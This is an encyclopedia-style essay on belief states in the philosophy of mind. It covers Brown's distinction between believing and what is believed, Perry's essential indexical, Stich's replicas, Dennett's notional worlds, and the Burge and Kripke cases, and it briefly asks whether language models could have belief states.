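# Belief states: what they are, and whether a system can have one apart from its sentences or outputs

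## Believing, what is believed, and the words that express it

To believe something, as philosophers and psychologists use the word, is to take it to be true. Most beliefs in this sense are mundane, such as the belief that one has a head, that a mug is on the desk, or that Jakarta is bigger than a breadbox. People hold them without reflection, and without the fervour or hesitancy that "I believe that" often conveys in conversation. Such beliefs are still important to how people understand each other. Mandelbaum and Ballarini, in their 2025 entry on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, give the example of Sydney, who walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one inside. Explaining her action requires both the desire and the belief.

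A belief state is whatever it is about the believer, in this case Sydney and not the fridge, that helps determine what she believes. Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing a belief state is, and some doubt that there are any. They also disagree about what can be in one. On nearly every account adult humans can, and on many accounts dogs and infants can too. More recently the question has come up for large language models, which are computer systems that produce text.

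### One belief on a sunny day

Brown (1992), in *Direct and Indirect Belief*, starts from a belief he has as he writes, that it is sunny outside. He calls the belief true and says it partly explains his decision to go without a coat. Both remarks seem right, but they can't be about the same thing. The first is about what he believes, that it is sunny, which would be just as true if he had formed no view of the weather. The second is about his believing it. Sunshine alone could not have led him to leave his coat behind, since a man who thinks it is snowing takes his coat whatever the weather. A false belief would have had the same effect. If it had been raining and a convincing blue sky had been painted on his window, Brown would still have gone out without a coat.

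Brown calls what he believes the object of belief, and his believing it the belief state. When he says his belief is rational and unshakeable, he is describing the state, since the object, that it is sunny, can only be true or false. He draws a parallel with perception. "Agnes sees an Angus" describes both a cow and Agnes, who is in one of the states that looking at a cow can produce.

People switch between using "belief" for the state of believing and for what is believed without noticing. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* compares the two to a house's having hot water in its heater and the water itself. Having hot water is a state of the house, whereas the water is a substance in the tank.

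The sentence is distinct from both the believing and what is believed. "It is sunny outside" has four words and is in English, while neither Brown's believing nor the fact about the weather has a word count. Different sentences can express the same proposition, as "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" do. The same sentence can also express different propositions, as "It is sunny outside" does when spoken in Texas at noon and in Oslo the next morning. It may be true in one place and false in the other. An actor on a dark stage can say the sentence without believing it, and someone who squints and reaches for sunglasses can believe it is sunny without ever putting that into words.

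Whether a creature without words could be in such a state is more contentious. Donald Davidson argued that it could not. If a dog barks up a tree into which a squirrel has run, crediting the dog with a belief requires saying which belief, and "that the squirrel is in the tree" seems too rich for an animal that may not know that trees have roots and need water. Davidson thought that a belief gets its content from a large network of surrounding beliefs, and that a dog's mental life is too limited to supply one. His critics reply that the dog knows plenty about trees, such as how they smell and their use in marking territory, and that people seem to have beliefs with much less surrounding knowledge. Someone who has never studied chemistry can believe that boron is an element while knowing almost nothing else about boron. The reply seems fairly strong, though it doesn't provide an English sentence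 that states the dog's belief exactly.

Philosophers call belief a propositional attitude, a stance that someone takes towards a proposition. Eric Schwitzgebel, in the current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), gives the general form as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P the proposition. For example, Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life. Someone else may fear, doubt or believe that it does, and the proposition is the same in each case.

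### Propositions, and what depends on what

A proposition has to be true or false, and it would still have a truth value, perhaps a different one, if things had gone differently. Brown uses the simplest candidate, a function p that assigns true or false to each situation w in the set W of possible situations. We can also treat the proposition as the set of situations w for which p(w) = true, which is easier to picture. The proposition that it is sunny is the set of situations in which the sun is shining at the place and time in question. "Sunny and cold" is the overlap of the "sunny" set and the "cold" set. One proposition implies another when its set lies inside the other's. To believe a proposition is to take the actual situation to be somewhere in its set.

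Treating propositions as sets of possible situations has a well-known problem. On the standard account of possibility, mathematical truths hold in every possible situation, so "1 + 1 = 2" and "the cosine of 0 is 1" pick out the same set. Anyone who believes the one would then believe the other, which seems absurd. Robert Stalnaker, who defends the approach, answered that mathematical beliefs are about sentences. The sentence "the cosine of 0 is 1" expresses a truth in some situations and not in others, because its words might have meant something else. According to Schwitzgebel, few philosophers have followed him. The main alternative gives propositions a structure more like that of a sentence.

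The set picture handles half-formed beliefs better than a theory on which a believer either has a whole sentence-like item or lacks it. A child learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" long before she has much idea what a doctor is. Stalnaker can describe her as able to rule out some of the situations in which Daddy is not a doctor but not others, and as able to rule out more of them as she learns. Brown expects his distinction between direct and indirect belief to hold in outline whichever theory of propositions is right.

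A second piece of vocabulary concerns the believer. Philosophers call a property intrinsic if a thing has it purely because of how that thing is. Mass is the standard example. Weight is not intrinsic, because it also depends on the gravity acting on the thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) quotes David Lewis's test that if a thing has an intrinsic property, so does any perfect duplicate of it. If we made a molecule-for-molecule copy of a woman and put it on the moon, the copy would have the same mass but a different weight. It would also have no nephews and no past, so being an aunt and having grown up in Ohio are not intrinsic either.

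Many writers call non-intrinsic properties relational. The label is loose, because having longer legs than arms involves a relation but seems intrinsic to the person. They usually mean a relation to something outside the thing that has the property, though metaphysicians have found difficult cases for that too.

Supervenience is one kind of dependence. Properties of kind A supervene on properties of kind B when no two things can differ in A without also differing in B. *Supervenience*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the slogan "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". For example, the shapes on a dollar bill supervene on the arrangement of the ink, because two bills with the same ink in the same places must have the same shapes. Being a genuine dollar does not supervene on the arrangement of the ink, because it depends on who printed the bill, and a perfect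 counterfeit has the same ink in the same places.

Showing that one sort of fact supervenes on another establishes only that the two vary together, not why they do. The entry on supervenience in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a circle's area and the length of its radius, which supervene on each other even though they can't each be what fixes the other.

Brown (1987) argues in *What is a belief state?* that what a person believes is like being a dollar rather than like the shapes, because facts about the person's history, environment and linguistic community help determine it. He defines the belief state as the part that a perfect duplicate of the person would share.

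### Beliefs at rest, and beliefs by degree

Brown presumably still believed that it was sunny while he was thinking about Burge and Kripke. Beliefs are unused most of the time, so an account of them needs the idea of a disposition, a readiness to do something under certain conditions. Salt in a dry jar still has the disposition to dissolve in water. Similarly, Corina is still a six-minute miler while she is asleep, provided there are conditions in which she would run a mile in that time.

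Schwitzgebel gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous. Harry's belief is occurrent on the rare occasions when the thought crosses his mind, and standing the rest of the time. Many authors use "dispositional" for what Mandelbaum and Ballarini also call "standing". This can cause confusion, because a philosopher who holds that Harry's belief is an item stored in memory can call it dispositional when it isn't occurrent and still reject the theory called dispositionalism.

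People also have beliefs they have never thought about. Most people who know that there are eight planets would agree at once that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. It is natural to say that they already believed all this, but much less natural to suppose that each belief was stored separately in their heads. Philosophers call such beliefs tacit, and a common proposal is that a person tacitly believes whatever follows quickly and easily from what they have stored. Because "quickly" is a matter of degree, this proposal sets no sharp limit on what a person tacitly believes.

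Belief itself seems to come in degrees. The usual formal treatment gives each proposition a number between 0 and 1, the believer's credence in it, where 0 is certainty that it is false and 1 certainty that it is true. One standard way to attach the number is by betting. Suppose someone thinks it three times as likely that the restaurant is open as that it is closed. Then p = 3(1 − p), which gives p = 0.75. A ticket that pays $1 if the restaurant is open and nothing otherwise is worth 0.75 × $1 + 0.25 × $0 to this person, so 75 cents is the most they should pay for it. (Engineers use "belief state" for a related but different thing, a probability distribution over the hidden states of some system.)

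It is not obvious how credence relates to plain belief. Someone holding one ticket in a very large fair lottery might have credence 0.9999 that it will lose. Many people feel that she needn't believe it will lose, and may reasonably treat the matter as open. Yet she believes that her son is at school, though her credence in that may well be lower, since children do skip school. If both descriptions are right, no credence threshold marks where belief begins, and belief and credence may be two different attitudes.

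### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple units that pass numbers to one another. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on another. Training adjusts the weights, and they normally stay fixed while the model is in use. When the network processes a text, each unit takes on a value, called its activation, that depends on the text. The network uses the final activations to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The context window is the stretch of text the network can take into account at once, including what it has just produced. The output may include a command that another program carries out, such as a web search, but this is also text.

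### What "apart from its sentences or outputs" could mean

The question of whether a system can have a belief state apart from its sentences or outputs can mean three things, and answering one tells us little about the others.

Brown's coat example suggests that a belief state is distinct from what the believer believes, the object of belief. That leaves open whether each determines the other. Brown thinks neither does: two believers in the same state can believe different things, and believers in different states can share an object of belief.

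The question may also be whether a belief state has the structure of a sentence. Some philosophers hold that it consists of a sentence in an inner code, with parts that the mind can recombine. Others compare it to a map, or to the weights and activations of a network, which need not divide into word-like parts. A language model produces sentences, but so does a printer, so producing sentences doesn't show whether a system's internal states are structured like them.

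A third question is whether a belief state is anything beyond a pattern in what the believer does and would do. Schwitzgebel imagines Rudolfo, who steps out of a spacecraft, becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan, and behaves in every respect like a normal person, though nobody knows what is inside his head. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points. The dispute is over whether how he behaves and is disposed to behave makes that true, or is only good evidence for something further that he might lack.

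The main positions divide largely over Rudolfo:

- Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an inner representation of it that plays the right causal role. In the version that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2018), in *Against dispositionalism*, defend, the representation has structure.
- Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to have the fitting pattern of dispositions, in which Schwitzgebel, in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, includes dispositions to feel and to reason as well as to act.
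- Interpretationists, chiefly Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system believes what the best rationalising interpretation of its behaviour attributes to it.
- Functionalists define belief by its typical causes and effects, and a functionalist can side with any of the three camps above.
- Eliminativists such as Paul Churchland expect a mature science of the mind to drop belief altogether, as chemistry dropped phlogiston.
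- Arthur Collins denies that believing is an inner state at all and likens it to being eligible to vote, a view that Stainton (1997), in *The Deflation of Belief States*, sets out to rebut.

Much of the older literature held that thermostats and chess computers have beliefs only on a strongly dispositional theory, or in a borrowed sense of the word. Mandelbaum and Ballarini, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, think language models give reason to question that assumption, because they might count as believers under a wider range of theories if their capacity to represent things is complex enough.

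## The belief state as the believer's own contribution

Before Brown, several philosophers had separated what a believer contributes from what the world contributes. They did so in the late 1970s and early 1980s while working on different problems. John Perry wanted to explain why a man stopped walking round a supermarket, Stephen Stich wanted to know what a scientific psychology can legitimately mention, and Daniel Dennett wanted to describe a mind without mentioning its surroundings. Their proposals overlap a good deal, but they disagree about whether the believer's contribution is itself a belief.

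### A trail of sugar

Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, hoping to catch the shopper with the torn sack and tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker each time he went round the counter. Finally he realised he was the shopper, and he stopped and rearranged the sack in his cart.

Perry had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He seems to have stopped because he came to believe, in his own words, "I am making a mess". "I" is an indexical, a word like "now" or "this" whose reference depends on who uses it, when and where. Perry calls it essential here because replacing it with another way of referring to him spoils the explanation. "I came to believe that John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry.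 If he had believed that he was Charles de Gaulle, "de Gaulle is making a mess" would have explained it equally well.

The same thing happens with times and places. A professor who has known all day that the department meeting begins at noon sits in his office until noon, then gets up when he comes to believe that the meeting starts now. A lost hiker who wrote the guidebook to the area knows which trail leads out from Gilmore Lake, but stands still until he comes to believe that this is Gilmore Lake.

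It is hard to say what these people came to believe. On the traditional view, it has to be a proposition, which can't be true for one person and false for another. "I am making a mess" doesn't pick out such a proposition on its own, because another shopper who said it would have been wrong. So someone who holds the traditional view has to replace "I" with a description. Perry tries "the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi", but he would still have needed to believe that he was that philosopher, which brings "I" back in. The description also might not fit him. If he had shaved and forgotten about it, and had gone to the A & P instead, the proposition about the bearded philosopher would have been false, but what he came to believe would still have been true.

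Perry then considers *de re* belief, which is belief about a particular person, however the believer thinks of him. Suppose there were mirrors at the ends of the aisle, and Perry saw his reflection, didn't recognise himself, pointed and said "He is making a mess." He would have believed of John Perry that he was making a mess, and he would have sped up.

Another option, letting propositions be true for a person at a time, doesn't explain why Perry stopped to fix his sack. "I am making a mess" was true for him in the supermarket, but anyone who reads his article believes that too, without being moved to fix a sack. Adding that the person and time must be the believer's own doesn't help. The professor could have written "My meeting starts now" on his board in the morning, correctly believing that the sentence would be true for him at noon. At noon he meets the added condition, but he stays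 in his chair if he hasn't noticed the time.

Perry admits that he has no conclusive argument against propositions that only he could believe or express, and only for as long as the occasion lasted. He rejects them because he believes in one common world rather than many private perspectives. A philosopher who is willing to accept private perspectives can therefore resist his conclusion.

Perry proposes classifying believers by their belief states as well as by what they believe. All the well-meaning shoppers who have ever been ready to say "I am making a mess" share a belief state, and given normal desires each of them will look in their own cart. But they believe different things, since each has a belief about a different person. Someone can also keep the same belief while their belief state changes. As the day goes on, the professor passes from "The meeting will begin" to "The meeting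 is beginning" and then to "The meeting has begun". All along he believes of noon that it is when the meeting starts, but the first state calls for preparation, the second for movement and the third for apology. Rip Van Winkle, by contrast, woke in the belief states he had fallen asleep in twenty years before, and so had a new set of mostly false beliefs, including that he was a young man.

To tell belief states apart, Perry imagines giving people a true-or-false exam whose sentences include indexicals. We could sort lost campers by whether they mark "This is Gilmore Lake" true, and we would learn something about which way each will walk. He thinks that for articulate, sincere adults, being ready to say the sentence is one criterion of being in the state. He leaves the question of why to the philosophy of mind.

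Perry took the two-level structure from the philosopher David Kaplan, whose *Demonstratives* circulated in manuscript from 1977. Kaplan distinguished a sentence's content from its character, which people often confuse when they talk about its meaning. The content is what someone says by using the sentence on a particular occasion, and it is true or false in each possible situation. The character is the rule, fixed by the language, that determines the content from the context (who is speaking, when and where). "I am making a mess" has the same character whoever says it, but its content is about Perry when Perry says it and about someone else when someone else does. If a clerk tells Perry "You are making a mess", the clerk's sentence has the same content as Perry's but a different character. In Perry's account, belief states correspond to characters and objects of belief to contents.

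### Stich's replicas

Stich (1978), in *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis*, starts by imagining an atom-for-atom replica of a living person. His principle of psychological autonomy is that the person and the replica share every property that a psychological theory should use to explain behaviour. Those properties supervene on the organism's current, internal physical properties, so its history and surroundings matter only if they affect its current internal physical state.

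Under the principle, a person and their replica can differ in many ways that we would ordinarily call psychological. For example, someone who watched the Watergate hearings on television remembers them, while a replica built years later can only seem to remember them. Stich argues that this difference doesn't affect what either of them does next. Similarly, when Jones writes in an exam that there is no greatest prime number, his belief explains his answer, whether he also knew it or had picked it up from someone who was guessing.

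In 1978 Stich defended the principle mostly by appealing to how obvious it seemed, and remarked that he had yet to find a psychologist who disagreed. In his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, he named the argument for it the replacement argument. Suppose someone secretly swapped Stich for his replica. The replica would behave just as Stich would have in any situation. Psychology is supposed to explain behaviour, so it can't need a property that one of them has and the other lacks.

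The strength of the argument depends on what counts as behaving in the same way. If Stich signs a form and hands over his car keys, he sells his car, but the replica sells nothing by making the same motions, because the car isn't his. Stich dealt with this by restricting the argument to descriptions of behaviour that fit both of them, but that restriction is close to what his critics dispute. *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* (Stich 2011, reprinted about twenty years after he wrote it) lists Tyler Burge and several others who denied that explanatory psychology does, or should, confine itself to what duplicates share. I think the argument does establish the weaker claim that whatever moves the person's hand must be something the replica has too.

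Stich then uses the principle against ordinary beliefs, with four cases. In the first, he believes that he has tasted a 1962 Château d'Yquem. His new replica would say the same, but it has never tasted any wine, so its belief is false. Next, Stich imagines being frozen, kept in Iceland for a century or two, and thawed out exactly as he was, still believing that it is the 20th century and that there are strawberry farms nearby. The third case borrows Hilary Putnam's idea of a distant planet almost exactly like Earth. Stich's double there says "Saul Kripke was born in Nebraska", but he is talking about a different man, who was born in that planet's South Dakota. In the last case, an ancestor of Stich's hears in 1700 that lizards dissolve in water. The ancestor's double hears the same story on the other planet, where the lakes contain a different chemical, XYZ, and some lizards really do dissolve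 in it.

In each case one belief is true and its physically identical counterpart is false. Stich assumes that if your belief is true and mine is false, we don't have the same belief. So the duplicates have different beliefs, and by the autonomy principle an explanatory psychology can't use these beliefs. It would have to exclude almost every belief about oneself, including the one that seemed to explain why Perry stopped.

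Perry's distinction removes much of the conflict, because the duplicates can share a belief state while believing different things. Stich partly concedes this in an appendix, where he says that if Jones and Smith each believe that he himself will win the next presidential election, it is natural to say that they have the same belief and equally natural to say that they don't. In his last note, Stich says he was delighted to find a very similar view in Perry's paper.

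That leaves the question of what the duplicates share. Jaegwon Kim thought that whenever a psychological state that involves something outside the person helps explain an action, it contains an "internal core state" that can explain the action. Belief is plausibly the core of knowledge, but there is no obvious candidate for the core of belief itself. Stich grants that what a person believes must somehow depend on both internal properties and outside relations, but he doubts that the internal part would be a belief. Whatever the wine drinker and his replica have in common accompanies a true belief in one and a false belief in the other, so on its own it has no truth value and isn't about anyone in particular. Stich considers that reason enough not to call it a belief.

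Others replied that the shared part does have a special kind of content. They called it narrow content, which is fixed by the believer's intrinsic properties alone, and accepted that it doesn't settle what the belief is about or whether the belief is true. Stich rejected the common complaint that nobody could say what the narrow content of any given belief was, and sketched a vocabulary for attributing it. He objected instead that sorting mental states by narrow content would leave psychologists unable to state many of the generalisations they need.

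### The world an organism is suited to

In his 1982 essay "Beyond Belief", Dennett called the shared part the organismic contribution and proposed a way to describe it. A zoologist who receives an unfamiliar animal in an unlabeled crate could infer from its thick white fur and broad feet that it is built for snow. Dennett thought that someone who knew everything about a person's insides, but nothing about where she was, could in principle similarly work out what sort of world her mind equips her to deal with. He called this her notional world. It can be unpleasant. A woman who bolts her door every night, for example, is prepared for a world with burglars.

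Duplicates have the same notional world. Stich's ancestor and his double are both prepared for a world in which the clear stuff in the lakes dissolves lizards, even though one lives among H2O and the other among XYZ. This partly answers Stich, because it gives the shared state something to represent. One difficulty is that an animal's fur suits it to the snow without being a belief about snow. A person's desires and physique also affect which worlds suit her, so the theorist has to separate their effects from those of her beliefs.

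Brown took up the idea in 1992 and noted that being suited to a world is a matter of degree. One could count a person as committed only to what holds in every world compatible with her being in the state she is in, but she would then be committed to little beyond her own existence. A stricter standard, which keeps only the worlds that suit her best, would commit her to more, such as that there are rabbits. But no standard would commit her to the belief that a particular ticket in a fair lottery will lose, because for every world in which it loses there is an equally suitable one in which it wins. Brown wasn't sure that suitability would order worlds enough for any of this to work.

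The computer scientist John McCarthy commented on a draft of Dennett's essay in *Comments on Dennett's "Beyond Belief"* (McCarthy 1980). He liked notional worlds and wanted Dennett to introduce them on page 5 of the draft instead of page 50, because he worried that readers would get bored before they reached them. He also thought that notional worlds should be partial. Someone may wonder whether 189 is prime, and McCarthy thought it might be worthwhile to imagine a partial world in which it is, though no complete and consistent world could be like that (189 is 27 × 7). If this works, it would ease the difficulty of representing mathematical beliefs as sets of possible situations.

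McCarthy objected to Putnam's planet, writing that any chemist can tell you that no compound of the known elementary particles could seem like water to a layman without being water. He conceded that gold can be faked pretty well, so a defender of the example could use gold instead. He also saw no need to choose one notion of belief. People, dogs and computers have various relations to sentences and to more abstract objects, and he suggested asking which of these relations best help us describe the phenomena connected with believing. He expected that in practice nobody would find a substantially different description that also fit, or prove that none existed.

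### Brown's definition

The accounts so far identify the believer's contribution by its effects on action, by what replicas share, or by a world that would suit it. In *What is a belief state?* (1986 in his own citation, 1987 in his university's repository), Brown defines a belief state using only the notion of what someone believes. He restates the definition exactly in a note to his 1992 paper.

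Let i be a person's total intrinsic state, and let s be the situation, including the person's history and linguistic community. Write f(i, s) for everything believed by someone in intrinsic state i in situation s. Two intrinsic states i and j belong to the same belief state when f(i, s) = f(j, s) for every possible s. In set notation, the belief state of someone in intrinsic state i is given by

B(i) = { j : f(j, s) = f(i, s) for every s }.

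Being in that belief state means being in one of the intrinsic states in the set. This has the same structure as Kaplan's account of character, because for a fixed i, f is a rule that maps each situation s to a thing believed.

Perry's lakes provide an example. Suppose three hikers each have only one belief. Ana looks at the water in front of her and takes it to be cold. Ben is just like Ana except for an extra freckle on his shoulder. Cy isn't looking at a lake, but he has read in a guidebook that Gilmore Lake is cold, and he believes it under that name. Call their intrinsic states i₁, i₂ and i₃, and suppose each hiker is first beside Gilmore Lake and then beside Clyde Lake, with the guidebook's names meaning the same in both situations.

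| Intrinsic state | Beside Gilmore Lake (s₁) | Beside Clyde Lake (s₂) |
|---|---|---|
| i₁ (Ana) | Gilmore Lake is cold | Clyde Lake is cold |
| i₂ (Ben) | Gilmore Lake is cold | Clyde Lake is cold |
| i₃ (Cy) | Gilmore Lake is cold | Gilmore Lake is cold |

Ana and Ben have identical rows, so if the two situations in the table were the only possible ones, they would be in the same belief state even though they differ physically. All three hikers believe the same thing at Gilmore Lake, but Cy is in a different belief state, since at Clyde Lake he believes something different from the other two. A single column shows only who believes the same thing in that situation. Ana's own row changes from one column to the next, so her belief state alone doesn't fix what she believes.

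The definition improves on talk of replicas. Replicas always share a belief state, but, as the freckle example shows, two subjects can share one without being replicas. The definition doesn't limit how much they may differ physically or what they may be made of. But the condition covers every possible situation, so two subjects who would believe different things in even one situation don't share a belief state, and no finite number of agreements can prove that they do.

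The definition also takes f as given. It sorts believers by what each would believe in each situation, but it doesn't explain why an intrinsic state and a situation give rise to those beliefs. A representationalist and a dispositionalist could both accept it and still disagree about nearly every entry in the table. We should also restrict the definition to things that would believe something in some situation, because otherwise stones and everything else that would never believe anything share a single "belief state".

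Perry's belief states are also smaller than Brown's. The shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" share one of the many states each of them is in, whereas f(i, s) covers everything a person believes at once. Particularists and holists disagree about whether a total belief state divides into parts, one for each belief. Brown's definition answers Stich's worry about the name. A belief state yields beliefs when combined with a situation, so it needn't itself be true or false, or be about anyone.

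### Are indexicals essential?

Some philosophers think the shopper, the best-known reason for distinguishing belief states from objects of belief, is a poor one. In their 2013 book *The Inessential Indexical*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that "I" isn't special, because replacing one name with another can spoil an explanation just as much. Lois Lane runs to the roof because she believes that Superman is there. "She believed that Clark Kent was there" doesn't explain her running, although Clark Kent is Superman. Nobody concludes from this that "Superman" is an essential name. Cappelen and Dever think Perry's cases are further examples of this familiar effect. They also deny that action needs a first-person belief. If François believes that François is about to be shot, he may duck without also believing that he himself is François.

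Perry's *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022) explains what he had meant by "essential indexical". In 1979 he had made the fairly modest claim that replacing the indexical destroys the explanation, or at least requires further assumptions to preserve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* is similarly cautious, and describes the shopper's new state as difficult or impossible to characterise without indexicals. That is a claim about how we describe and explain the state, and it doesn't imply that an agent must have the word "I", or anything like it, in order to act. Perry's later work emphasises "self-informative" ways of finding things out, such as looking down at one's own cart, and "self-effecting" ways of acting, such as reaching into it. For the shopper to act, information about the mess has to be able to guide the shopper's own hands.

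Lois's case also differs from that of Perry, the shopper, because only his requires an indexical. We can repair the explanation of Lois's running by adding that she believed Clark Kent to be Superman, but to repair the explanation of Perry's behavior we must add that he believed he was John Perry, where "he" stands for his "I". Perry supports the point with two lost campers who would mark all the same guidebook sentences true and still disagree about where they are. The example is weaker than it looks, because campers who knew their own names and the date would disagree about a sentence such as "Smith and Jones are at Gilmore Lake at noon on 4 July". A 1977 paper by Perry has a better example in Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. He can read everything there is to know about Rudolf Lingens and the library without finding out who or where he is.

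Cappelen and Dever can reply that Lingens, like Lois, has failed to connect two ways of thinking about one man. How much this reply would damage the notion of a belief state depends on how we describe Lois's case. If her Superman and Clark Kent ways of thinking belong to two different propositions, then differences in what people believe may explain both her case and the shopper's, and neither case gives a reason to add belief states. If there is only one proposition, Lois's case shows that people can believe the same thing by being in different states, and the argument for belief states no longer needs indexicals.

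Stich's replicas raise a separate issue. The believers are physically identical, so no difference in their internal ways of thinking could explain why one has a true belief and the other a false one. Brown's definition doesn't mention indexicals either. Under it, belief states have a different role from objects of belief as long as the entries in at least one row of the table differ between columns, as they do in Ana's row.

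## How a belief state and a situation fix what is believed

Ana's belief changed from one lake to the other because she was looking at different water. In 1979 Tyler Burge described a case in which the believer's life stays the same and only other people's use of a word changes. Brown builds his 1992 account of belief on this case and on another that Saul Kripke published in 1979.

### Arthritis in the thigh

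Burge's character, whom Brown calls Art, learned English in the normal way. He has pains in his thigh from a rheumatoid ailment, and he accepts the sentence "I have arthritis in my thigh". Arthritis is a disease of the joints, so nobody can have it in the thigh. The natural way to describe Art's mistake is to say that he believes he has arthritis in his thigh.

Suppose that Art's life had gone the same way, including every conversation from which he learned the word, but that his community used "arthritis" for rheumatoid ailments in general. He would accept the same sentence, which could well be true given what it meant in that community. Burge concludes that Art would then have believed a different proposition, that he had the broader kind of ailment in his thigh, and would not have believed that he had arthritis there. Burge made the same argument with sofas and contracts, so it doesn't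 depend on anything special about diseases. It also avoids McCarthy's complaint about Putnam's planet, because it requires only that a word be used differently, not that impossible chemistry be true.

Art is internally the same in both situations, so he is in the same belief state. If Burge is right, that state doesn't determine what he believes. Brown thinks this is less disturbing once we compare believing with seeing. Someone looking at an apple could be in exactly the same perceptual state if she were looking at a wax apple, or at half an apple with its cut side hidden. Nobody expects the state of her head to determine which of these she sees.

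Brown distinguishes two claims about how belief states and objects of belief are related. A person's total object of belief is the collection of everything they believe.

- Essential characterization: the same total belief state always comes with the same total object of belief. In the notation of Brown's definition, f(i, s) = f(i, t) for any two situations s and t.
- Complete characterization: the same total object of belief always comes with the same total belief state. If f(i, s) = f(j, t), then i and j belong to the same belief state.

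Particularists think each thing believed has its own partial belief state, so they can make a stronger version of each claim about those partial states. Art's case refutes both versions of essential characterization, because the whole of what he believes, and even the one belief about his thigh, could differ while his state stayed the same.

### Pierre and the two names of London

Kripke's Pierre grows up in France speaking only French. From what he hears about London, which he calls "Londres", he comes to accept "Londres est jolie", and so believes that London is pretty. Later he moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours without translating, and comes to accept "London is not pretty". He never realises that "Londres" and "London" name the same city.

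Brown changes the ending so that Pierre moves to a lovely part of London instead and comes to accept "London is pretty". Pierre would then believe that London is pretty through two states, one he got into in France and one he got into in England. He could have been in either state without the other. So a Pierre who never left France and a Pierre who had never heard of "Londres" would believe the same thing about London through different partial belief states, which refutes the stronger version of complete characterization.

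Brown thinks the weaker version still holds. The two Pierres differ in some of their other beliefs, since only the one who stayed in France believes that the sentence "Londres est jolie" is true. Brown suspects that any difference between total belief states will make some difference to what the person believes, though he offers no proof.

| | Total belief states | Partial belief states |
|---|---|---|
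| Same state, so same object | Art's case refutes it | Art's case refutes it |
| Same object, so same state | Brown thinks it holds | Pierre's case refutes it |

Cherniak (2015), in *Belief Content and Belief State*, goes further than Brown. He argues that whenever only someone's belief state seems to change, a change in the propositions they believe explains the case just as well. When Perry realises that he is the messy shopper, for example, the description "some shopper" drops out of what he believes. Even if this explanation works for Perry, it doesn't account for Art, whose beliefs differ between the two situations while his state stays the same.

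### Direct belief, and the comparison with weight

Some of what a person believes may stay the same whatever the situation. Brown, who had drawn an early version of the distinction in his dissertation, *Beliefs and Their Objects* (1982), calls a belief direct if the person would have it in any situation while in the same belief state. They believe everything else indirectly. In the notation above, the direct beliefs of someone in intrinsic state i are the propositions that f(i, s) includes for every s. Art believes only indirectly that he has arthritis in his thigh. A better candidate for a direct belief is that he has the disease called "arthritis" in his thigh, because he believes that however his neighbours use the word. (Ana's two entries in the earlier table have nothing in common, but only because the example gave her a single belief. A real hiker would also believe, at both lakes,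 that the lake in front of her is cold.)

The definition guarantees that people in the same belief state have the same direct beliefs, but not that they have any. Brown gives three reasons for thinking they do, though he doesn't expect them to persuade anyone who doesn't already agree. One is Dennett's idea that a person's state suits her to some worlds better than others. The set of worlds she is best suited to is a proposition associated with that state. Another is that if we could describe the state only in physical terms, it would be hard to see how it combines with the situation to produce a belief about London.

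Brown's third reason comes from Kripke's original version of the Pierre case. Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that it isn't, yet in Kripke's words he "lacks information, not logical acumen". If the French had used "Londres" for some other British city, Pierre could have been in exactly the same belief state without contradicting himself, so the contradiction isn't a fault in that state. His deeper beliefs, that the city called "Londres" is pretty and that the city called "London" is not, are consistent. Brown thinks we should judge Pierre's rationality by these beliefs.

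Burge took his case to rule out any theory that explains belief entirely by the believer's intrinsic properties. Brown agrees that no true theory has the form "Art believes P if and only if C(Art)", where C describes only Art's insides. But he points out that the same goes for weight, which physics deals with in two steps. It starts from the person's mass, say 70 kilograms, and a general law (weight equals mass times the local strength of gravity) then gives the weight in any place, about 690 newtons in Texas and about 110 on the moon. Brown hopes for a theory of belief in two steps as well:

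x directly believes P if and only if C(x).

x believes Q in s if and only if there is some P such that x directly believes P and R(s, P, Q).

R plays the role of the law of gravity here, taking us from a direct belief P and a situation s to a belief Q. The comparison makes the theory look somewhat more developed than it is. Physicists can measure mass without weighing anything and can state their law in one line, whereas Brown says little about C and gives only some of the conditions for R. Stalnaker discussed the same comparison in 1989 and doubted that the approach would work as well for belief.

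### Four clauses

Brown's sketch of R has four clauses, each of which gives a way for someone to believe Q in a situation s:

1. Direct belief. Whatever x directly believes, x believes in every situation.
2. Acquaintance. Suppose x directly believes that the F is G, and that being the F is purely a matter of x's acquaintance with something. If y is the F in s, then in s x believes of y that it is G.
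3. Competent use. Suppose x takes a sentence to be true and can use it competently. If the sentence expresses Q in s, then in s x believes Q.
4. Large majority. If Q is true in more than n per cent of the worlds in which all of x's direct beliefs are true, x believes Q.

Brown adapts the acquaintance clause from David Lewis. Anyone can work out that the tallest spy is a spy. Even if Fred is the tallest spy, people who have worked this out don't necessarily believe that Fred is a spy, because they can think of him as the tallest spy without ever having come across him. Someone who is staring at Fred and thinks "the person I see who looks like this is a spy" does believe it of Fred.

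The word "purely" deals with a harder example, which Brown owes to Gilbert Harman. Suppose you saw Adams and then Bates this morning. You think the first is a spy, the second isn't, and the first is bald, so you conclude that the spy you saw this morning is bald. In fact Bates is the spy, but you clearly don't believe that Bates is bald. To give the right answer, the clause must exclude "the spy I saw this morning" as an F. It does, because being a spy isn't a way of being acquainted with you.

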